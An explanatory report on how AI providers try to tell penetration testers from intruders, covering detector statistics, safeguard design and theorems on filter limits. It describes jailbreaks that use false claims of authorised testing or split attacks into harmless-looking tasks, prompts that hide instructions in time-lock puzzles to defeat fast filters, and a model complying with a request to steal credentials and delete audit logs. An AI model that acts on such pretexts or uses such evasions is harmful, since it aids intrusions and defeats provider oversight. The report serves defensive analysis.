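# Can AI Providers Detect Requests to Bypass Security Controls, and Who Is Responsible for Detecting Them?

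## What providers are asked to detect, and what they can see

AI models can find weaknesses in software, write code that exploits them and, given the tools, run that code against working systems. Security professionals rely on these abilities. Companies pay penetration testers to break into their networks before criminals do, and testers want much the same help from a model as intruders would. Providers, the companies that train models and serve them to others, try to help testers and stop intruders. How well they can do this depends first on what they can see.

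A security control is "a protection measure for a system", according to the shortest definition in *security control*, a glossary entry from NIST, the US standards agency. Examples include a login page that requires a password and then a code from a phone, a permission that lets only the payroll department open the salary file, and an audit log that records who opened it. NIST's catalogue of controls lists these under identification and authentication, access control, and audit and accountability, respectively. Bypassing these controls means getting in without the code, reading the file without the permission, or acting without leaving an entry in the log.

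Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports that criminals planning a mass attack had a script that skipped the second login step on a popular system administration tool, though they still needed a valid password. The script exploited an assumption of trust that a developer had written into the tool's code. Google's analysts have high confidence that an AI model helped to find and exploit this flaw, but they do not believe the model was Google's Gemini.

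Requests of this sort are common among the offenders providers catch. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) classified the activity of 832 accounts that Anthropic, the provider of the Claude models, had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. They used MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. Of these accounts, 84.4% had used Claude for evading defences, and 54.9% had used it for methods listed under "Impair Defenses", which covers switching off or weakening protective tools. The researchers chose accounts with enough detail to classify, so the shares describe well-documented offenders and may not hold for those nobody noticed.

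### Bypassing a system's controls and jailbreaking the model

Providers train a model to refuse some requests, and they filter its inputs and outputs. A jailbreak is a way of prompting the model that gets past these safeguards. It targets the provider's own protections, whereas a request to bypass a security control concerns a computer that belongs to someone other than the provider.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* has separate rules for bypassing security controls on computer systems and for bypassing Claude's own safeguards. The first forbids users to bypass "authentication systems, endpoint protection, or monitoring tools without authorization". The second forbids jailbreaking without Anthropic's prior permission. Anthropic can look up whom it has allowed to attack Claude's safeguards, but it has no such list for other computer systems. The exception for those systems is also broad. Users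 may test systems they own, systems whose owners have agreed, and systems within the scope of an authorised bug bounty, a scheme in which a company pays outsiders to report flaws.

Jailbreaks and requests to bypass security controls can each occur without the other. *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (Rescorla, 2026) points out that some people jailbreak models to get explicit images or disinformation. Someone who wants to get past a login check may simply ask and get an answer. Often, though, people jailbreak a model to get help bypassing a security control. Google reported in November 2025 that attackers were posing as security researchers, or as students in capture-the-flag competitions, where contestants break into systems set up for the purpose. In one exchange, an attacker asked Gemini to find vulnerabilities on a system that was already compromised, and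 Gemini declined. When the attacker asked again as a competitor in such a contest, Gemini gave information that could help exploit the system. The attacker went on using the same pretext for weeks.

The pretext also worked in a much larger operation. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude to target roughly 30 organisations and broke into a handful. The operators told the model that they worked for legitimate security firms and were running defensive tests. They also split the attack into small technical tasks that each looked legitimate in isolation. In both cases the jailbreak consisted largely of a false claim that the work was authorised, or at least harmless. A provider cannot treat such a claim by itself as an attack on the model, because real testers truthfully say the same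 thing.

A model that breaks rules on its own initiative, with no user asking it to, is a different problem.

### Four parties and their views

Four parties hold pieces of the evidence.

- The provider sees the text of requests and answers, uploaded files, the model's tool calls, and data about the account.
- The deployer is a business that builds a product or service on the provider's model. It knows what the product is for and usually knows more than the provider about the customers who use it.
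- The user is the person or organisation whose request reaches the model. Users know why they are asking and what they do with the answer, though an honest one can still be mistaken about how far a permission extends.
- The owner of the target system knows whom it has authorised and can read its own logs. It does not normally see the conversation with the model, or learn that there was one.

Anthropic uses the term "users" for individuals, businesses that build on its models, and those businesses' customers. This keeps the rules simple but obscures the difference between what a business knows about its customers and what the provider can see. A security firm that sells a testing product built on Claude may have a signed agreement with every client, but unless the firm passes that information on, the provider sees attack-like requests from one business account.

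How much the provider sees depends heavily on how people use the model. In a plain chat, someone asks for a script, receives it and leaves. An agent, a model that can take actions through software tools, leaves a longer record. Rescorla explains that the model produces specially structured text naming a tool, a surrounding program runs the tool, and the result goes back to the model. Even if the tool runs on the user's own machine, the instruction and the result pass through the model, where the provider can inspect them. This let Anthropic follow the espionage campaign from reconnaissance to data theft, estimate that Claude had done 80 to 90% of the tactical work, and notify affected organisations. In Guru and colleagues' study, 80% of the accounts had misused Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programming, so these longer records are now common.

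Even a full trail doesn't show the most important information, which is who owns the system and whether the owner agreed to the activity. The provider may see the target's address in a command and see a password succeed, but a hired tester's work could produce the same record. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from the association of leading AI companies, describes detecting malicious intent in this field as "very difficult". It recommends looking for clues beyond the text, such as the actor, the type of target, and whether the help would remove a real obstacle to an attack.

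Irregular's *Navigating Dual-Use*, a 2024 article by an AI security company, lists clues a provider can use when it can't establish consent. The first is how harmful the request looks on its face. Unusual encryption across large parts of a file system, for example, suggests ransomware more than privacy. The second is technical difficulty, since textbook methods are available anywhere, while expert ones interest a smaller group, most of whom work for organisations that can prove who they are. The third is the user's history, because a newcomer who opens with advanced exploitation differs from someone with a long record of defensive research. The fourth is timing, because most machines are still vulnerable to a flaw published yesterday but not to an old one. These clues are sensible, but they help a provider judge how likely harm is, not whether there is consent.

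Account data are also weaker evidence than they seem. Intruders steal API keys, the credentials that let a customer's software call a model. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a political hacker who ran a campaign for a month entirely on stolen keys, mixing the traffic with that of the keys' owners. To the provider, such activity appears to come from a legitimate customer with a good history. Google has found attackers using intermediary services and automated sign-ups to get anonymous access and move from one account to the next. Even confirming the account holder's identity, which has its own difficulties, would not always show whether a request is legitimate. One intruder whom Anthropic tracked claimed to have collected bug-bounty payments of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that the same person had broken into and extorted.

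Anthropic's investigators acknowledge that they see only the use of Claude, and a provider whose model writes a working script in a chat will not usually learn whether anyone ran it. Guru and colleagues account for this in their method for scoring how dangerous an account is. Traditional formulas multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, so a zero anywhere makes the whole score zero. That works for forecasting whether an attack will succeed, but it would give a zero to an account that had produced working malware with no known victim, or to a beginner who happened to make a self-spreading exploit with no ill intent. The researchers instead add the actor's threat profile, the model's contribution, and the observed or potential impact, so the score stays meaningful when one of them is absent or unclear. The resulting score measures how worrying a case is and does not predict whether an attack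 will work.

### How to measure a detector

With evidence this incomplete, any detector will miss some intruders and stop some legitimate users. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a provider receives 10,000 security-related requests in a day and 100 of them are malicious.

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious requests | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Legitimate requests | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
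| All requests | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Recall is the share of malicious requests that the detector catches, here 90 out of 100, or 90%. The false-positive rate is the share of legitimate requests that it wrongly flags, here 495 out of 9,900, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged requests that are malicious, here 90 out of 585, or about 15%. So even with 90% recall and a 5% false-positive rate, the detector is wrong about more than five of every six requests it flags.

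Precision is low because so few of the requests are malicious. If 1,000 of the 10,000 requests were malicious, the same detector would flag 900 of those and 450 legitimate ones, and its precision would rise to two thirds. Precision measured in a laboratory test, where perhaps half the prompts are malicious, is therefore a poor guide to precision in daily use. A provider can also choose stricter settings, which catch more intruders but block more testers.

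All of this assumes that somebody knows which row a request belongs in. The Frontier Model Forum recommends testing the precision and recall of classifiers, the separate automated systems that judge whether a request or an answer is in a restricted category. This is manageable in a test because the testers supply the labels. In live traffic, the right label often depends on whether the owner consented, which the provider cannot see. Recall is especially hard to measure there, because a missed request looks like any other until a victim, an investigator or a later pattern exposes it.

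The labels can also mean different things. A classifier may flag a request for exploit code, a category the provider restricts, when the person asking is an authorised tester. The flag is right if the aim is to detect the category, but a false positive if the aim is to detect malice. Anthropic allows for this by telling users in its policy that a block "does not by itself indicate a violation". A published error rate therefore means little unless readers know which of the two aims it was measured against.

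### Ability, duty and cost

The word "responsibility" combines three questions: who can detect a bypass request, who has a duty to detect it, and who is liable when detection fails. Suppose an intruder uses a coding assistant, built by a deployer on a provider's model, to get past a medical clinic's login check and copy patient records.

Who could have detected the bypass attempt depends on what information each party had. The provider may have had access to the commands, the deployer may have known that the customer signed up that morning with a false company name, and the clinic may have had a record of a login at an odd hour. Perhaps they had enough to act on only if they combined what they knew.

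Whether any of them had a duty to look depends on what they promised and what the law requires, not on ability alone. Anthropic tells its users that a dedicated team carries out detection and monitoring, and that if it suspects a violation it "may" warn them or limit, suspend or end their access. This wording allows Anthropic to act, but it doesn't promise the clinic, which is not a party to the policy, that anyone is watching.

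The clinic must first pay to restore its systems and deal with its patients, whether or not it could have seen the attack coming. It can then try to recover the money from the intruder, an insurer, the deployer or the provider. A law requiring providers to monitor would not by itself settle whether the clinic could recover anything from them. If a court made the provider pay, that would not by itself show that the provider could have distinguished the intruder's request from a tester's.

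## Why the wording of a request does not reveal its purpose

A penetration tester hired by a company to attack its login page may ask a model for a script that tries a list of leaked passwords, and an intruder can send exactly the same request. The wording does not show which of them has a contract with the company. Irregular makes a similar point about Wireshark, which records network traffic, and Metasploit, which runs known exploits. Defenders and attackers both regularly use these standard security programs, and only the operator's intention determines whether the outcome is good or bad.

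### Identical text, identical treatment

A detector that receives only the text has to give both of these people the same verdict or, if it has a random element, flag both requests with the same probability. Suppose it flags this text 30% of the time. It will then catch 30% of the intruders who send it and wrongly flag 30% of the testers, so its recall on this text equals its false-positive rate. The provider can change this figure, but at 100% it blocks every tester who sends the text, and at zero it helps every intruder. A more intelligent detector would do no better, because the text does not contain the information that separates the two.

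Across many requests, a detector can do better than chance if intruders and legitimate users tend to word them differently. In an invented example with only two wordings, A and B, intruders use A in 70% of their requests and legitimate users use it in 20% of theirs. A detector that flags A has a recall of 70% and a false-positive rate of 20%, a gap of 50 percentage points. No detector that relies on the text alone can achieve a wider gap, because the two groups' wording differs by only that much. If intruders respond by using A in only 20% of their requests, the gap shrinks to zero.

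This argument doesn't apply to a detector that has evidence beyond the wording. A provider can treat two identical requests differently if it knows that one account belongs to a verified security firm, or if it sees which system a command is aimed at.

### When malicious requests are rare

With 100 malicious requests in 10,000, the detector in the earlier example was right about only 15% of the requests it flagged. Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, shows how precision changes when malicious requests are rarer still:

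precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ (recall × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate))

The base rate is the share of all requests that are malicious. Assume, for illustration, that it is one in 10,000, and that the detector has a recall of 99% and a false-positive rate of 1%. In a million requests, the detector would catch 99 of the 100 malicious ones and wrongly flag 9,999 legitimate ones. Its precision would be 99 / 10,098, or 0.98%, so only about one flagged request in a hundred would be malicious. For even half of the flags to be right, the provider would have to cut the false-positive rate to about 0.01%.

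The rule is often easier to apply to odds. Before any flag, the odds that a request is malicious are 1 to 9,999. A flag multiplies them by the recall divided by the false-positive rate, here 99, which brings them to about 1 to 101. When testers and intruders send the same text, the recall and false-positive rate for that text are equal, so the multiplier is 1 and a flag does not change the odds. Other evidence still can. If some fact about an account were 100 times as common among intruders as among legitimate users, and were unrelated to the wording, it would raise odds of 1 to 101 to roughly even.

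A detector with 1% precision can still be useful. In the example, it narrows a million requests to about 10,000 and keeps nearly all the malicious ones. This helps a provider decide which requests to examine more closely, but a flag alone is a poor reason to close someone's account. Irregular lists several responses between allowing a request and refusing it. A provider can allow the request and monitor the user, or allow it only after verification. It can also keep monitoring a user after refusing a request.

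### What happens when the user states a purpose

Many requests come with a preamble that explains why the user wants something. In *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at Irregular, tested how much such a preamble matters. They gave three frontier models two requests that differed only in the intent stated in the preamble. Both requests gave the model credentials for an Amazon cloud account and asked it to search all the account's storage for files with words such as "password" in their names, download those files, and delete the previous 24 hours of audit logs. All three models refused one request and complied with the other.

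This pair of requests shows that a few words around a task can change whether a model deletes an audit log, though a single pair can't establish how often models behave this way.

A model can reasonably refuse someone who announces a crime, because legitimate users seldom do that and the announcement is strong evidence of malice. A claim to be a tester is much weaker evidence of good intent, because an intruder can copy whatever wording worked last time. A model that relies on stated purpose will therefore mostly catch intruders who are careless or candid, and it may still refuse defenders who truthfully state their authorisation.

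### Judging the content instead

Linder and colleagues propose that providers judge the technical content of a request and ignore its stated purpose. To develop scales for doing this, cybersecurity experts wrote benign, dual-use and malicious prompts and rated them on trial versions. They then looked for pairs of prompts with the same ratings that a reasonable policy might treat differently, and used those pairs to improve the scales. The table applies the five final scales to the cloud-credentials request.

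| Dimension | What the experts judge | Rating of the credentials request |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive action contribution | How much of an attack the model would carry out by complying | Meaningful: the model would perform core steps of the theft |
| Offensive risk | How much harm could follow if the user meant harm | Moderate: stolen secrets and missing logs could enable further break-ins |
| Technical complexity | How much security expertise the answer would demonstrate | Low to moderate: the steps are mostly standard cloud operations |
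| Defensive benefit | How far the answer could improve the user's defences | Limited without more context, though a rare audit might need similar steps |
| Expected frequency for legitimate users | How often defenders would ask for this in normal work | Low: defenders rarely search everywhere for credentials and then clear the logs |

The experts rate the model's contribution relative to the whole attack. Checking a private codebase for syntax errors contributes nothing, and checking it for common vulnerabilities contributes a little. If the model also writes exploits for the vulnerabilities it finds, its contribution is meaningful. If it then looks for exposed targets and runs the exploits against them, it has carried out most of the attack.

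A provider can turn the ratings into rules. The strictest of the paper's sample policies allows only requests with low offensive risk and at least moderate defensive benefit. A provider following it would refuse the credentials request with either preamble, which removes the inconsistency. The provider would also refuse a request to review a company's domain-name settings and suggest more secure ones, although the experts thought this would contribute almost nothing to an attack. Linder and colleagues consider this policy too restrictive and present two looser ones that use all five ratings. They do not recommend a particular policy, because the choice depends on how much risk an organisation will accept.

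The ratings can capture differences that a list of forbidden topics would miss. The researchers compare two requests for help making a program start automatically, one on a Windows computer and one on a Cisco network device. MITRE ATT&CK puts both under the same attack technique. The experts rated the Windows request as low-risk, fairly easy and quite common among legitimate users. They rated the Cisco request as medium-risk and requiring more expertise, and thought few legitimate users would make it. Irregular's *Same Request, Different Outcome*, a summary of the research, describes the aim as replacing the question "is this offensive?" with a comparison of offensive utility and defensive value.

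However, the framework does not distinguish a tester from an intruder. Suppose a company hires someone to check whether its staff would notice stolen cloud credentials and missing logs. The tester's request would get the same ratings and the same answer as an intruder's. Linder and colleagues accept this and write that the true intent behind a request "cannot be reliably deduced in general" from the request alone. Their framework helps a provider decide which requests are worth answering when it does not know who is asking.

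They also acknowledge practical limits. Experts assigned the ratings by hand, so a provider would need to automate them for use on live traffic. The experts sometimes disagreed, for example about how much experience someone needs to extract data from the file that stores a Windows network's account passwords. Their estimates of how often legitimate users make a request were especially subjective, because each expert drew on a different career. Jailbreaks could undermine the ratings, and judging prompts one at a time can miss an attack split into harmless-looking parts. The researchers therefore call their approach "necessary but not sufficient".

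The framework rates how often legitimate users make a request, but not how often malicious users do. Under Bayes' rule, a request that legitimate users rarely make is suspicious only if malicious users make it more often. Linder and colleagues suggest adding a rating for malicious users, and note that the ratio of the two frequencies may matter more than either one. To measure that ratio, the provider would need examples of malicious requests that it had identified in some other way.

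### Can a filter always recognise harmful content?

Two groups of researchers have proved that, in some circumstances, a detector cannot even determine what a request or an answer contains.

In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) start from Rice's theorem, a 1953 result that no procedure can correctly determine for every possible program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. Acting as malware is a property that only some programs have, so no filter can correctly classify every program that a model might receive or write. The theorem assumes computers with unlimited memory, and the researchers acknowledge that it does not strictly apply to real ones, but they point to malware detection as evidence that the problem is hard in practice too.

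Their other result does apply to texts of limited length. It concerns a filter that reads only the model's answers and tries to block those with a forbidden meaning. The proof needs three assumptions:

- The model can rewrite its answer according to any code the user specifies.
- The user may know how to reverse the code, while the filter does not.
- A coded answer counts as forbidden if the original was forbidden and the recipient can decode it.

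Suppose a filter permits some answers and forbids others. The user may know a secret code that turns a forbidden answer into a permitted one, just as two people can agree that "the parcel has arrived" stands for a stolen password. To keep the forbidden answer from the user, the filter must then forbid the permitted one too. This applies to every permitted answer, so the filter must forbid everything or permit everything.

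The proof depends heavily on the third assumption, which requires the filter to rule out every code that any user might have in mind. Few providers would hold themselves to that standard. The user also has to tell the model which code to use, and those instructions may be visible to a filter that checks requests as well as answers. Glukhov and colleagues concede that their proof does not cover such a filter, although they expect it to face the problem of predicting what a program does. They also leave out detectors that examine a model's internal workings. Models in 2023 often made mistakes when applying codes, but the researchers expected tools that run programs to remove that obstacle, and agents now use such tools routinely.

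A provider can use a filter to read requests before they reach the model. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove that for some models, a provider cannot build such a filter that is much faster than the model and still recognises harmful requests.

The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, a calculation that is quick to set but slow to solve. In the classic version, from 1996, the setter multiplies two large secret prime numbers, p and q, to get n. The solver starts with a number r and squares it t times, keeping only the remainder after division by n each time. The setter can take a shortcut by dividing 2^t by (p − 1)(q − 1) and using the remainder as the exponent of r. As far as anyone publicly knows, a solver without p and q has to do the squarings one after another, so extra computers do not help much.

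As a toy example of the shortcut, let p be 5 and q be 11, so that n is 55, and let r be 2 and t be 10. The solver starts with 2 and squares ten times, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 55, and gets 4, 16, 36, 31, 26, 16, 36, 31, 26 and 16. The setter divides 2^10 (1,024) by 4 × 10, which leaves 24, and then divides 2^24 by 55, which also leaves 16. The shortcut saves little with numbers this small, but it saves an enormous amount of work when n has hundreds of digits and t is very large.

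In the proof, an attacker locks a harmful instruction with such a puzzle and hides the result in the seemingly random word choices of an innocent-looking prompt. The model has enough time to solve the puzzle and follow the instruction, but a much faster filter does not, so it cannot distinguish the prompt from an innocent one. The proof assumes that innocent prompts vary a great deal, which they do in practice, and that the filter cannot see the model's internal workings.

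Ball and colleagues prove that a model with this weakness exists, not that every model has it. They say that the model they construct may behave in a "contrived" way, but argue that weaknesses which once looked artificial have caused real damage, citing a 2016 theft of more than $60 million from contracts on Ethereum, a blockchain. They also extend the result to slower, more powerful filters, but only if the model cooperates with the attacker, for instance by sharing a secret key.

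Both proofs are about disguised content. The tester and the intruder at the login page make their request without disguising it, and even a filter that interpreted it perfectly could not identify which of them had permission.

### Does the cryptography still hold?

The filter theorem assumes that its puzzles cannot be solved without the repeated squarings, which nobody has proved. Ball and colleagues rely on the fact that no one has found a general shortcut in decades. *Optimization Modulo Integer Linear-Exponential Programs* (2025), a mathematical paper that builds on the same assumption, calls it well established.

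In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms. This matters for the theorem because anyone who could find p and q from n could use the setter's shortcut, and the security of RSA, a widely used encryption method, depends on p and q being hard to find. According to bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026), the Financial Times reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the findings had not broken the version of RSA used in online finance. This suggests that the classic puzzle still works, but outsiders cannot confirm that while the companies withhold the details.

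A sufficiently powerful quantum computer would break the classic puzzle. Ball and colleagues mention newer puzzles that may survive one, because they rest on a version of "learning with errors", a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Anthropic recently found a quantum attack on some lattice problems. CIRG, a group that reviews cryptographic incidents, says in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack affects certain lattices with extra algebraic structure, and that using it against the current US standards is far beyond practical reach. Anthropic reported no better attack on lattices without that structure, and some of its other results strengthen the case for relying on them. CIRG also mentions attacks on structured lattices that run on ordinary computers, but these are only slightly faster than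 exponential, which is far from efficient. A puzzle that uses unstructured lattices would therefore still be a reasonable basis for the theorem.

Shafi Goldwasser, one of the researchers behind the theorem, takes a similar view of cryptography as a whole. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) concludes that, on the evidence available today, the field's mathematical foundations are not crumbling. She also co-founded a company that sells encryption products.

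One version of the result holds without any of these assumptions. If a model and an attacker share a secret random key as long as the hidden instruction, they can use the key once to disguise a harmful prompt, and no amount of computing power will reveal the prompt. A provider would have to worry about this only if its model were already set up to work with the attacker.

### What the theorems leave open

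Although some prompts provably defeat every fast filter, the number of intruders a real filter misses depends on how often intruders send such prompts and whether the provider's model would respond to them. If, again with invented figures, 1% of malicious requests are perfectly disguised and a filter catches 90% of the rest, it still catches about 89% of all malicious requests. Similarly, companies use antivirus software because it stops a good deal of malware, even though no program can recognise all of it.

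The theorem's conditions may also not hold for a particular provider. An ordinary model would not normally search a prompt's word choices for a puzzle unless someone had trained or instructed it to, and a filter might detect the instruction. A company that runs its own model can examine the model's internal workings, which the filter in the proof cannot do. It can also use a slower filter, at least for the requests that concern it most.

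Still, a good average on past traffic may not last, because intruders choose their wording and more of them will use any kind of disguise that works. The 1% in the example could grow quickly without the provider noticing.

Most intruders don't need cryptography, though, if they can write what a tester would write. The more the two groups' requests overlap, the harder it is for a detector to tell them apart. Providers have to estimate the overlap from real traffic because no theorem gives its size.

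## How providers block requests in real time

A provider cannot tell from a request whether the system's owner has consented, but it still has to decide whether to answer, usually within seconds. It relies on several safeguards, any one of which can stop the request or cut off the answer. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes these safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's flagship model in July 2026. OpenAI has since released stronger models, but its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), from September, describes much the same design with a few additions.

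Suppose someone gives Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, the address of a company's customer portal. They ask it to find a way in without a password and write a script that exploits the flaw. The company may have hired them to test the portal, or may never have heard of them.

### From the request to the block

The model itself may refuse. OpenAI trains its models to decline work that its policies forbid, and for Astra it added simulated computer environments that teach the model to avoid harmful actions as well as harmful text. The policy for GPT-5.6 lets ordinary users learn about security, debug code and look for vulnerabilities in searches led by a person. It does not let them run long automated searches for vulnerabilities, or chain exploits against live third-party systems. The policy probably prohibits the portal request. But jailbreaks can defeat a refusal, so OpenAI does not rely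 on training alone.

OpenAI also runs fast classifiers on every conversation. They check only whether it concerns cybersecurity or the other field they cover, biology and chemistry, without judging malice. If any classifier flags the conversation, it goes to a slower model, called a safety reasoner, that OpenAI has trained to apply its policy. This model identifies which category of threat, if any, a response falls into, and blocks the response if that category is high-risk.

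This arrangement saves much computing. If 50,000 of a hypothetical million messages concern security, the slow model processes only those. But errors accumulate, because the slow model never receives the requests that the fast classifiers miss. If the classifiers pass on 95% of malicious requests and the slow model catches 90% of those, together they catch 85.5%. The classifiers therefore need to be broad, even if they pass on many harmless questions about firewalls.

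GPT-5.6 Sol was among the first OpenAI models with a further safeguard that works while the model is writing. As a language model produces each word, it computes numbers, called activations, that encode what it is processing. OpenAI trains classifiers to recognise patterns in these activations that suggest the model is about to produce harmful content. When a classifier detects such a pattern, the system stops sending text to the user while a separate check examines the content. The system then ends the answer if the content is harmful and resumes it otherwise. The patterns differ between models, so OpenAI has to train new classifiers for each one.

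Unlike the filter in Ball and colleagues' proof, an activation classifier can flag a disguised request once the model's internal activations reflect the request's real meaning. It can still miss some requests, because an attacker can look for prompts that do not produce the activation patterns it detects.

If one of these layers blocks the portal request, Codex lets the user easily retry it on a less capable model. A tester may still get some useful help from that model, and an intruder can use it too, but gains less than from the more capable one.

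### What Anthropic blocks, and why

Whether the provider blocks the portal request also depends on which kinds of requests it allows. Anthropic has published a detailed list for Claude Fable 5, whose classifiers sort cybersecurity requests into four categories.

| Category | What belongs in it | Two examples | Intended response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Work that helps attackers far more than defenders, is plainly criminal or could do very great harm | Writing ransomware; tampering with logs | Block |
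| High-risk dual use | Work that could do great harm but is routine for security professionals | Bypassing authentication; developing exploits | Block, until Anthropic can better limit access to known good actors |
| Low-risk dual use | Work that more often serves defence | Scanning publicly accessible systems; finding vulnerabilities that other models can find | Allow many requests, but still block a large fraction |
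| Benign use | Ordinary defence and administration with little chance of abuse | Fixing known vulnerabilities; analysing logs | Allow, with some mistaken blocks |

The portal request is high-risk dual use because it asks for both an authentication bypass and an exploit. Anthropic accepts that penetration testers do such work every day, but Fable 5's classifiers do not check who is asking or who authorised the work. Anthropic intends them to block such requests from both hired testers and intruders.

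The same is true of requests to evade malware detection or alter an audit log, which are in the prohibited category. Anthropic acknowledges that defenders regularly use some of these techniques, but prohibits them because they can be very harmful and are common in real attacks. So for most requests to bypass a security control, Fable 5's classifiers do not solve the problem of telling testers from intruders, though refusing both makes it less pressing.

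Finding vulnerabilities is the only activity that Anthropic splits between two categories. Defenders have to find a flaw before they can fix it, and Anthropic notes that the security community has long considered finding and responsibly disclosing flaws beneficial on balance. But attackers also need flaws, so Anthropic divides this work by uplift, which is what the model adds to an attacker's abilities beyond the tools already available. If many widely available models can find a vulnerability, an attacker gains little from Fable's help, while the defender can still repair it. If only Fable can find the vulnerability, its help could give an attacker a new ability. Anthropic places this second kind of search in the high-risk category and tries to block it, along with the automatic generation of exploits.

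The reasoning is sound, but the line is hard to apply. Nobody knows which flaws a code review will uncover until it is done, so a classifier has to judge the request by indirect signs, such as how demanding the search is. The line also moves as other models improve. Within a few months, several models may be able to find a flaw that only one can find now, and a provider that does not update its classifiers will then be withholding help that attackers can get elsewhere.

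Because these restrictions come from the safeguards, a provider can offer the same model with different sets of safeguards. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) explains that the two products share the same underlying model. Fable is generally available and has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply to use Mythos.

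OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on tasks that required writing a proof-of-concept exploit, a program that demonstrates that a flaw is real. Astra completed 2.4% of them with its standard safeguards and 92% with the looser safeguards of Daybreak Blue, an access level for approved defenders. For red-teaming, in which testers imitate an attacker, the figure rose from 7.4% to 76.9%. Defenders without Daybreak Blue access therefore lose nearly all of Astra's help with such work, as do intruders.

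### When is it worth blocking a request that is probably harmless?

A short calculation shows why a provider might refuse people who are almost certainly honest. Let p be the probability that a request is malicious, given everything the provider knows about it. Let c_b be the harm of blocking a legitimate request, and c_m the harm of answering a malicious one.

If the provider blocks the request, it makes a mistake with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × c_b. If it answers, it makes a mistake with probability p, and the expected cost is p × c_m. Blocking is the cheaper choice when

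p × c_m > (1 − p) × c_b

Collecting the terms that contain p gives p × (c_b + c_m) > c_b, and so

p > c_b ÷ (c_b + c_m)

Suppose that answering a malicious request does a thousand times as much harm as blocking a legitimate one. A provider that accepts this ratio should block any request whose probability of being malicious is above 1 ÷ 1,001, or about 0.1%. It should therefore block a request even when it is 99.8% sure that the request is legitimate.

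The threshold, expressed as odds, is c_b to c_m, or 1 to 1,000 here. In the earlier example with one malicious request in 10,000, a flag raised the odds that a request was malicious to about 1 to 101. Those odds were too low to justify closing an account, but they are well above the threshold for blocking the single request.

The rule accounts for what Anthropic calls its safety margin, a band of probably harmless requests that it blocks on purpose. Anthropic explains the margin in words and a diagram, without a formula. A request must "look very clearly safe" to get past the classifiers, and the company made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for its earlier models. More capable models can do more harm when misused, so c_m rises and the threshold falls. If c_m goes from 100 times c_b to 1,000 times, the threshold drops from about 1% to about 0.1%. The provider then blocks every request whose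 probability of malice lies between those two values, although it allowed them before and at least 99 out of 100 of them are legitimate.

Anthropic's classifiers sort requests by category rather than by malice, but the same reasoning applies if p is the probability that a request belongs to a category the provider wants to stop. Anthropic still blocks a large fraction of low-risk requests because they often resemble high-risk ones.

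OpenAI also chose to be strict. It describes its approach as deliberately conservative and acknowledges that it can cause friction for harmless users. According to OpenAI, the cyber safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol blocked roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on previous models. Most of the increase probably came from blocking a wider range of requests. A detector that already catches more than a tenth of malicious requests cannot catch ten times as many, and OpenAI found that its reasoning monitor performed about as well as the one for the previous model, GPT-5.5.

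Other features of the two companies' safeguards follow from the same formula:

- **Uplift.** The harm c_m should include only what the answer adds. If an intruder could get the same help from a free tool, c_m might be only ten times c_b, and the threshold would rise to about 9%.
- **Weaker models.** A user who can retry on a less capable model loses less when the first model refuses. If this cuts c_b to a tenth, the threshold falls from about 0.1% to about 0.01%, so an easy fallback makes stricter blocking easier to justify.
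- **Suspicious accounts.** OpenAI trained Astra with a second, stricter refusal boundary, which it applies to accounts that it considers higher-risk. At this setting the model declines most of the dual-use work it would normally do. If a request alone has odds of malice of 1 to 5,000, it is below the threshold of 1 to 1,000. Evidence about the account that multiplies those odds by ten brings them to 1 to 500, and the same words now justify a block.

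Providers can only roughly estimate the formula's inputs. Nobody can easily check whether a classifier's estimate of 0.1% should have been 0.05% or 0.3%. The calculation also assumes that a block prevents the harm, but an intruder may rephrase the request or go to another provider. If that happens half the time, blocking prevents only half of c_m and the threshold roughly doubles.

The blocked tester bears most of c_b, and the owner of an attacked system bears most of c_m. The provider chooses the balance between them but bears only part of each, through lost customers, damage to its reputation or a lawsuit.

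### How much the monitors catch

OpenAI published recall figures for the combined system of fast classifiers and safety reasoner on GPT-5.6.

| Field | Recall on prompts | Recall on answers | Overall recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 74.9% | 79.8% | 80.6% |
| Biology | 87.7% | 89.7% | 94.8% |

In these tests, the system missed about one in five of the cybersecurity cases that OpenAI wanted it to catch and about one in twenty of the biology cases. The gap makes sense because much ordinary security work resembles an attack.

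OpenAI built the test set itself and made it difficult. The cases included borderline or plausibly high-risk conversations from real traffic, examples from its investigators, and synthetic examples of behaviour it had not yet seen. Experts and employees checked them. Recall is probably higher than 80.6% for blatant requests, but it could be lower for a careful intruder's methods because a company can draw real examples only from misuse it has noticed. The figures also leave out the model's own refusals, which would stop some of the requests the monitors miss.

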